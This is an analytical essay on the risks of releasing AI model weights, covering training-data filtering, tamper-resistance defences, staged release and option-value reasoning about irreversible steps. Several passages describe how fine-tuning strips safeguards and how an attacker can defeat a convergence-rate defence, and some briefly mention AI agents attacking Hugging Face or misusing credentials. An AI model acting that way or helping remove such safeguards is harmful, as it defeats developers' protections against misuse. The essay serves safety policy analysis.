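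The filter started with a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 biology papers. In the strict version, software discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training text. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked these documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

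The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still did poorly on questions about it after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Their general abilities matched those of the unfiltered model.

The result is promising, but it has four limits:

- A filtered model could still answer the questions when the researchers put a text containing the answer in front of it. An additional defence prevented this, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied texts together.
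- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, such as laboratory methods, and not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse.
- The models were tiny. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights.
- Someone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run 10,000, so the main obstacle may be finding good training material. The team behind the biology questions spent more than 200,000 dollars creating them and the related data.

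Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss with little effect, so how well the method works may depend heavily on how a developer applies it.

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and makes harmful retraining slower. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing defences on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. At one training speed, the model recovered the forbidden biology in 23 to 70 steps with every defence. The paper's own method changes the weights so that the model gives the same answers but ordinary training makes almost no progress. The change takes seconds to apply, even to a model with 20 billion weights.

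They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training speed by making the model somewhat larger, at a cost that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They proved the same for a broad class of similar methods. Their method may still be useful against accidents, such as a business weakening a model's safeguards while adapting it. It won't stop a determined and knowledgeable attacker, and the developer can't strengthen the defence in a copy the attacker already has.

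Since no safeguard is sure to last, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without any. To find this out before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on questions about practical laboratory work. Other leading open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological ability available in open models, and it published the weights.

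Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. This is the right test because it measures what a capable outsider could do with the weights. But the result applies only to the training methods and tools OpenAI had at the time. Better methods and tools may make the same weights more capable years later, when the developer can no longer act on a new result.

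### What a developer can do after release

A developer that regrets a release can still reduce the harm. The measures below differ in whom they affect.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from major hosting sites | Fewer new users find the model | Existing copies and other sites |
| Licence terms | Companies with a reputation to protect follow them | People who ignore them |
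| High computing needs | Most individuals can't run the largest models | Groups that can rent chips |
| Newer models | Many users move on | Users who prefer the old one, perhaps because someone has removed its safeguards |
| Preparing defenders | The same misuse does less damage | Harms for which no good defence exists |

Licences do little to stop anyone who doesn't fear a lawsuit. Meta's licence prohibits military use, yet Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

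Computing needs are a better barrier for now. The journalist 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. Both versions are far too large for a home computer. But 16 data-center chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each would hold the compressed version with room to spare. At 3 dollars an hour per chip, renting them would cost about 1,150 dollars a day, which a criminal group could afford. Companies that rent out chips could check who their customers are and what they run. That would restore some of the control the developer gave up, though not over people who own their hardware.

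Newer models replace older ones slowly and unevenly. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. So people take up new models quickly, but many older ones stay in use. If a model starts with a million users and their number halves every six months, about 15,600 are left after three years. Those users are unlikely to be typical, since some will have kept the model for something that newer ones refuse to do.

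Preparing defenders is the only measure in the table that works even if every copy stays in use. It takes time, so a developer gets the most from it by starting before release, for example by giving software companies early access so they can find and fix flaws in their products.

### Staged release

A developer can cancel a release until the weights are public. In a staged release, the developer uses that time to widen access step by step, with the weights last. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, releasing smaller versions first, but developers now more often stage by type of access. When the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users and offered it through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

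A trial through an API reveals faults in the model as the developer built it, but not in the versions that others will make from it. Developers can find some of those faults too by letting customers train the hosted model further. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning an open release should leave such training largely unrestricted, so that the developer sees realistic misuse while it can still respond.

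Casper and colleagues also discuss an intermediate stage in which users run most of the model themselves and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. Nobody can run the whole model without the developer, which could still switch it off. However, attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden parts, at least in small models. Passing data back and forth also slows every answer.

Releasing a model in stages is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop. The developer should decide beforehand which findings would delay releasing the weights and how long each stage must last to reveal them.

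### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 shows how a developer can use the time before it releases a model's weights, and how short that time can be. On 23 October the company made the model available in its apps and through its API. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November, and they appeared on that date, 12 days after the launch. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face.

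K3.1 Pro is an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

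Moonshot then measured the difference by giving the model the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the program itself. The model had to exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing, and had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
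| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The comparison is unusually informative because few developers publish results for the version they chose not to release. The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But the extra training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal reversed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The base model also kept whatever it had learned about security before the extra training. A well-funded group could try to restore the lost points, and the 90.5 percent result shows roughly what the same base model can reach.

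According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says it succeeded, since K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3, and Moonshot can't withdraw it if that turns out to be a problem.

The 12 days were long enough for customers to notice common faults, but Moonshot had announced the deadline at launch, before any customer had tried the model, so delaying would have broken a public promise. A developer that wants to be free to delay can announce which tests the model has to pass before release, rather than a release date.

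### The risk a release adds

Moonshot's reasoning depends on a comparison with existing models. Many writers on open weights make the same comparison and call the difference in risk "marginal risk". If criminals can already get equally good help elsewhere, one more model gives them almost nothing new.

The result depends heavily on which models the developer uses for comparison. Moonshot pointed to closed models that had been public for at least three months. But someone who tries to hack with a closed model faces filters, monitoring and blocked accounts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that when government agencies tested Kimi K3 against American closed models, they switched off the closed models' safeguards. This is fair for comparing ability, but it overstates what a criminal can get from the closed models. The agencies also found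 that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

K3.1 Pro is better compared with other open models. On Moonshot's test, it scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes as open. Judged by that test alone, the release added little to what attackers could already download.

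Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. Suppose each new release raises the yearly chance of some serious harm by 10% compared with the models already available, and every developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases the chance is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times what it was, even though each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, the total never falls by itself.

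In November 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends that developers periodically review whether the accumulated trend calls for a stricter limit. It also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more kinds of people can reach it and nobody can monitor them. Under the framework, developers should judge the model by what a well-resourced group could make of it and consider how well society could cope with the resulting harm.

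The framework then sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green model, because the risk stays acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards. The developer stages or restricts the release of a yellow model and suspends the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only society's defences are left to limit the harm.

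The framework is sensibly structured, but it doesn't specify how much lower the limits should be, so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach different decisions. Z.AI also publishes open weights and has a commercial interest in where the limits fall. The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because a developer can cut off misbehaving agents that run on a hosted model, but no one can do that for every copy of a released model.

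### The case for release

Some benefits of open weights exist because nobody can take the weights back. When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, businesses that had built it into their products lost access overnight. A downloaded model would have kept working. It would also keep working if its supplier raised prices, retired the model or went bankrupt.

Outsiders can also examine an open model much more closely, and some research on how models work requires the weights, which an API doesn't provide. Independent testers can check a developer's claims, and other developers can adapt the model to a small language or a specialised profession that a large company would ignore. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts more than 160,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama.

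Defenders also benefit from released weights. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help contain the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines without sending sensitive records to a supplier. One case doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to find and fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and many small organisations are slow to install fixes.

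Supporters of release and their critics disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Otherwise, it argues, speculation about catastrophe would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal, largely agrees, but in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, he accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release. He would block one only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, though he expected one to eventually.

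Özcan and colleagues reply that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake, because the evidence may come only after a dangerous model is public. The limits of current tests make this problem worse. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A rule that permits release until someone proves a model is dangerous therefore allows the most mistakes where testing is weakest, and developers can't correct those mistakes.

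Buytaert's standard is reasonable for a government ban, which binds everyone and may only push a release to another country. It is too demanding for a developer deciding about its own model, because the developer can wait. If it offers the model through an API for another six months, it may learn that the model is more dangerous than its tests suggested. Another company may also publish an equally capable model in that time, so that releasing the weights adds almost no risk. The delay hurts people who need to run the model themselves, especially when no comparable open model exists, which is also when a release adds the most risk.

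## Ranking the actions and deciding how much evidence each needs

A developer can resume a paused training run within minutes but can never recall published weights. The other steps in building and releasing a model fall between these two. The table ranks eight actions from most to least reversible, assuming a careful developer with good security. For a pause, "stopping" means ending the pause and resuming the run.

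| Action | Who controls all the copies? | How long does stopping take? | What does restoring the earlier state cost? | What remains afterwards? | What would move it up or down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | The developer | Minutes | Idle chips and a little repeated work | Lost time | Down if the pause is long and rivals are close |
| Keeping a saved copy | The developer | Minutes, by deleting the copy or its encryption key | Almost nothing | Any copy a thief has taken | Up with offline storage, down with each extra networked copy |
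| Training a capable model | The developer | Under a minute with good controls | The computing spent since the last good checkpoint | What staff learned, any stolen copy, anything the model did outside | Down with weak security or internet access |
| Using a model inside the company | The developer | Seconds, once someone notices a problem | Checking code, closing accounts | Disclosures, decisions and faster research | Up with narrow permissions, down with open internet access |
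| Selling access through an API | The developer and its cloud partners | Seconds to a day | Disruption for customers | Customers' saved answers, and abilities that others have distilled | Up with a few vetted customers, down with copies on customers' own networks |
| Deleting the last copy | Nobody | Impossible once the copy is gone | Training a similar model | The loss of the exact model and of the evidence in it | Up if the developer keeps the data, code and settings |
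| Publishing a method | Everyone who has saved the paper | Impossible | Impossible | The knowledge | Up if the developer withholds the details |
| Releasing the weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Impossible | Impossible | Every copy, and every version made from it | Up only if the developer stages the release and stops before the weights |

The order of the last three rows is a matter of judgment. Deleting the last copy ranks above publishing because the developer can train a similar model, at a cost that falls each year. Publishing a method ranks above releasing weights because readers still have to build a model with it, and rivals might soon have found it anyway. But if a method lets a small team add a dangerous ability to a model it has already downloaded, publishing it is about as hard to undo as releasing weights.

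### Where the order changes

Using a model internally can have more lasting effects than offering it through an API. If a hosted model only translates text for 50 vetted companies, little except the translations remains after the developer withdraws it. An agent inside the developer's own company with open internet access and staff credentials can disclose secrets, create accounts and damage other companies' systems. A developer should require more evidence before allowing this agent than before offering the translation service, even though the agent has no outside users.

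A poorly secured model belongs near the bottom of the table from the day it exists, even if no customer ever uses it, because someone could steal it.

Most actions also become harder to undo the longer they last, as customers build products on a model and staff build on its work. The ranking therefore applies to an action's first days, and a developer should reassess it periodically. A plan that combines several actions should take the rank of its least reversible part. For example, a company that starts selling API access and announces a date for publishing the weights should judge the whole plan as a weight release.

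### What the chance to wait is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out why a reversible choice is worth more than its immediate results suggest. The main paper, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), was about developing natural areas. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging next year, but if they allow logging now and later learn that the forest was valuable, they can't bring it back. The benefits of logging must therefore also make up for what Arrow and Fisher call the "loss of options".

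This extra value exists only under three conditions, which Sunstein quotes from Fisher's later work. The decision maker must be uncertain about the costs and benefits, expect to learn more with time, and face at least one choice that can't be reversed.

Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, which is what a decision maker can expect to gain from being able to learn more before making an irreversible choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting and then choosing, minus the expected value of the best choice the decision maker could commit to today. It doesn't depend on the decision maker disliking risk. The chapter also warns against adding it to the other benefits of preservation, since it only corrects a calculation that left out the possibility of waiting.

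Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the model is safe, publishing it today brings 100 units of benefit, and publishing after six months of testing brings 90. If it is dangerous, publishing it causes 90 units of harm. The tests will show which it is, and the developer currently puts the chance of danger at 20 percent.

| Decision | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
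|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +100 | −90 | 62 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then publish only if safe | +90 | 0 | 72 |

The quasi-option value is 72 − 62, or 10 units. A developer that compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish now and lose those 10 units.

### A limit on the chance of danger

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let B be what the developer gains by going ahead now instead of waiting one period if the model is safe, H what it loses by going ahead if the model is dangerous, and p the chance that it is dangerous. Going ahead is better when (1 − p) × B is larger than p × H, which means when

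p < B / (B + H).

In the example, B is 10 and H is 90, so the developer should publish now only if the chance of danger is below 10 percent. If waiting were not an option, publishing would be better than never publishing whenever the chance of danger was below about 53 percent.

Now suppose the developer offers the model through an API and can withdraw it, so that a dangerous model does only 6 units of harm. The limit rises to 10/16, or 62.5 percent, so the developer could reasonably release the model even if it thought the model was more likely than not to have a fault. But H depends on the kind of harm as well as the kind of release. H might be 6 for a model that gives poor advice for a few days. If the model could help someone make a pathogen before the developer withdrew it, H could be close to 90 for the API too, and the limit would be about 10 percent again.

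A hosted model falls between these two cases because its weights could be stolen. If the yearly chance of theft is 5 percent, the chance of losing the weights within three years is about 14 percent. If a stolen copy does as much harm as a published one, H is 0.14 × 90 + 0.86 × 6, or about 18, and the limit is 36 percent. If the yearly chance of theft is 20 percent, the limit falls to about 18 percent. Better security therefore lets a developer go ahead on weaker evidence about the model itself.

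The formula also applies to pausing. If a needless pause causes a loss of 1 unit and continuing with a dangerous model causes a loss of 90, a pause makes sense when the chance of danger is above 1/91, or about 1.1 percent. Just above that threshold, about 90 out of 91 pauses would be needless, but pausing would still be the right policy. If a needless pause caused a loss of 5 units, the threshold would be about 5.3 percent.

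All these figures are invented, and the example makes several assumptions:

- One period of waiting shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the developer then acts on the answer.
- Waiting causes no harm beyond the benefits it delays, and a pause prevents the harm completely.
- Benefits and harms fit on one scale, and B and H include what happens to outsiders as well as to the company.
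- The developer cares only about expected values, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing 100 like a certain loss of 1.

### How strong a test has to be

The limit tells a developer how low the chance of danger must be, and so how good its tests must be. Suppose the developer starts with a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one fails with probability q. After a pass, the chance of danger is

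0.3 × (1 − q) / (0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.7).

With B still at 10, this gives the required strength of the test for three sizes of harm.

| Harm if the model is dangerous (H) | Go ahead if the chance of danger is below | Share of dangerous models the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62.5% | No test needed |
| 90 | 10% | 74% |
| 450 | 2.2% | 95% |

A developer rarely knows what share of dangerous abilities its tests catch. It can estimate this roughly by giving copies of a model a known dangerous ability, having a separate team test them, and counting how many the team identifies. If the team finds 15 out of 20, the test might narrowly support a decision with a limit of 10 percent, but not one with a limit of 2.2 percent. For the second decision, the developer would need a better test or a more reversible version of the step.

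### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting gains nothing if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Fisher (1997) makes this point in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, about the theory he helped to found. If waiting reveals that a model is dangerous only with probability q, and the developer publishes the model when no danger is found, the limit becomes B/(B + q × H). With H at 90 and q at one half, the limit rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Someone who asks for a delay should therefore be able to say which tests will run during it and what they could find.

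Some harms appear only when many people use a product. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this with two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely society is to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 2 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn whether AI is harmful, adopting it would be worthwhile when the chance of harm was below 50 percent. In Gans's model, that limit rises to about 66 percent if society can reverse adoption, because wide use is the quickest way to find out whether AI is harmful. If society can't reverse it, full adoption at once is best only when the chance of harm is below about 34 percent, and at 50 percent it is best to start at half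 scale.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) are more cautious, concluding in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that society should adopt such technologies gradually. Gans traces the difference to their assumption that society learns as time passes, regardless of how much it uses the technology. With AI models, people learn both over time and through use. Testers can discover in a laboratory that a model is good at hacking, but they may need millions of conversations to discover that it encourages delusions in a few users.

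A developer can often get both kinds of information from a small, reversible trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar rule for regulators, who would first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to businesses that buy AI, which can learn from a pilot project while leaving the larger decision open. But the trial has to resemble the final step, so an API trial is only a partial guide to a weight release.

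### When learning favours boldness

The prospect of better information doesn't always favour caution. The economist Larry Epstein showed this in 1980 for decisions whose effects carry over directly into later results. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses one of his examples, in which a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If the firm expects to learn more about the price, it may buy fewer machines or more, depending on how easily workers can replace them.

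Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a substance that may be toxic and whose damage depends on the total amount people have consumed. If scientists will soon measure the damage, people can adjust their consumption later, which is a reason to cut back less today. But their future will also depend more on what the scientists find, which is a reason to cut back as a precaution.

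Which effect is larger depends on people's attitude to risk. For one common family of preferences, better information calls for more caution only if relative risk aversion is below 1. This number measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. Gollier and colleagues found that irreversibility itself always favours caution, but that the other effects can outweigh it.

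Narain and colleagues replied that the conditions in this research are sufficient but not necessary, so the case for caution can hold even where they aren't met. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. The original result also holds for any all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to publish a given model's weights. Epstein's point matters more for decisions about how much to do, such as how much of its research a company hands over to AI. In that case, the company can't conclude that it should do less this year just because it expects better tests next year.

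### Losses on both sides

Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. More practically, going ahead and holding back may both do lasting damage. For example, a country that burns less coal to slow climate change may build more nuclear plants, which carry irreversible risks too. Some harms from delaying a model, such as a lost lead, can also be permanent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, adds that withholding weights can hold back defenders as well as attackers.

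B can include such losses. If waiting six months would cause a permanent loss of 40 units instead of 10, the limit for publishing the weights rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent. Sometimes waiting is the less reversible choice. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw that a new model could fix, they can steal records during the delay, and nobody can make those records secret again.

Sunstein argues that irreversibility in its everyday sense makes a serious harm worse but doesn't by itself justify special precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody regulates to prevent it. A developer should therefore ask both whether an action will have lasting effects and how large they will be.

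### Harms that nobody can measure

The limit depends heavily on H, which developers can't measure well for the worst harms. If H in the example were 450 instead of 90, the limit would be 2.2 percent, and if it were 18, the limit would be about 36 percent. The argument may therefore seem too imprecise to be useful.

The formula is more useful when solved for H. Going ahead makes sense only if H is smaller than B × (1 − p)/p. If testers put the chance of danger at 2 percent, the harm would have to be less than 49 times what the developer gains by not waiting. People who can't put a number on a disaster may still be able to say whether it would be more than 49 times as bad as a six-month delay. It clearly would be for a step that could cause an epidemic, and almost certainly would not be for a translation service. The formula is of little help only when the harm is close to the limit, and then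 a developer can wait or choose a smaller step.

The chance of danger is also uncertain. If one team of testers estimates it at 1 percent, another estimates 15 percent, and the limit is 10 percent, their disagreement is a reason to test further. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change, that waiting may help even if nobody knows the probabilities, as long as it reveals something about them.

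Some losses may not be measurable on the same scale as benefits. Sunstein gives the extinction of a species as an example of a harm that differs in kind. For such harms, a fixed rule may be better than weighing harms against benefits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes one for open weights, arguing that it would be irresponsible to release any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. A fixed rule is also harder for a company to argue its way around when a release would be profitable.

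### Small steps that add up

A developer can take many steps that are each easy to undo and still end up in a position it can't reverse. A company might let an AI agent read its code, then change it, then manage its servers, and then not replace the engineer who used to do the work. The company could revoke each permission in seconds, but after two years no one on the staff may know how to run the systems without the agent.

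Small risks accumulate in the same way, for example over a series of open-weight releases. If each expansion of a model's use has a 1 percent chance of leaving an effect that nobody can remove, 50 expansions have about a 39 percent chance of leaving at least one. Gollier and colleagues point to asbestos and carbon dioxide as harms that depend on accumulated exposure.

One remedy is to set a limit on total risk in advance and count each step against it. With a limit of 10 percent and a 1 percent risk per step, the developer could take ten steps before it needed new evidence. Another remedy is to limit the pace. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it, and that learns both by expanding and by waiting. The company may gain more from success, or suffer less from harm, than society does.

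An adaptive speed limit provably gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company learns privately. The regulator caps how far the technology can grow in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. This is hard to apply to AI because the regulator would need a measure of growth, such as the number of users or the systems an agent can reach. Some side effects also become visible only after some time, so a regulator who raises the cap quickly after a few quiet months could miss them.

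### Cheap patches and costly changes

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses the economics of options to model how companies update AI products. A company can make a patch, such as further training or a price change, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. In the model, the company does best by leaving the product alone while its condition stays within a certain range, patching at the lower end and pivoting at the upper end. This produces long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional large ones, a pattern Buhai considers typical of AI companies.

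The model also includes debt, which can distort the timing of a pivot, but by no more than a new owner's expected cost of making the change after a takeover. Debt doesn't affect the timing of patches that a new owner could easily undo. Buhai therefore favours certifying companies that can reliably return to earlier versions and that introduce changes gradually.

His paper supports the idea that companies can make small changes often if they keep them cheap to reverse, and that designing products in separable parts helps. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show that companies actually behave this way, but it lists tests that could refute its model. For example, if the model is right, companies will publish fewer performance results just before a major release, so steady or rising publication would count against it.

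In Buhai's model, "reversible" also means cheap for the company or its new owner to undo, which is only part of what matters in a safety decision. A patch that led some users to stop taking their medicine would count as fully reversible if the company could restore the old version the next day. His measure of welfare adds the company's value to its customers' gains and leaves out harm to anyone else. A developer could use Buhai's model to plan updates, but not to decide which updates need the most safety evidence.

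### A procedure for a proposed step

The following procedure applies the ranking and the formula. The running example is a company that wants to let its internal research agents use the open internet.

1. **Name the lasting effects.** The developer writes down what would remain if it stopped the step after a day, a month and a year. For the agents, the list includes posts, messages, accounts and any confidential text in their search queries. For a release of weights, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends a memorandum that states the period it covers, the groups affected, and each group's chance of getting the ability with and without the release.

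2. **Find the least reversible part.** Reading web pages leaves little behind, but posting text and logging in to other companies' systems can leave a great deal. The developer should judge the whole plan by the posting and the logins, even if the agents will spend nearly all their time reading.

3. **Ask for a smaller or staged version.** The agents could work with a stored copy of the web, or read live pages through a system that blocks posting and logins. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, lists other ways to limit a trial, including the share of requests, the kinds of tools, the number of tool uses and the running time. If the smaller version provides most of the benefit, the company may never need the larger one.

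4. **Set the evidence required.** The developer estimates B and H for the version it has chosen, works out the limit, and picks tests strong enough to get below it. It should do this before seeing any results, because it is easy to lower a standard that a finished model has just missed. For an action near the top of the table, ordinary testing and monitoring may be enough. For one near the bottom, the developer should also have outsiders check its estimates, since it has a commercial interest in a low H.

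5. **Decide beforehand what would trigger a reversal.** The trigger should be something staff can observe, such as an agent trying to log in with a credential that nobody gave it. The plan also names who can stop the agents without asking permission, and sets a date when the approval expires unless someone renews it. If a step can't be reversed, the trigger has to come before the final stage, as a list of findings that would cancel it.

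A decision not to act also needs a trigger for review. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* says developers should define what would reopen a release decision. For example, a company that withholds a model's weights could agree to review the decision when someone else publishes an equally capable model, or when software companies have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit.
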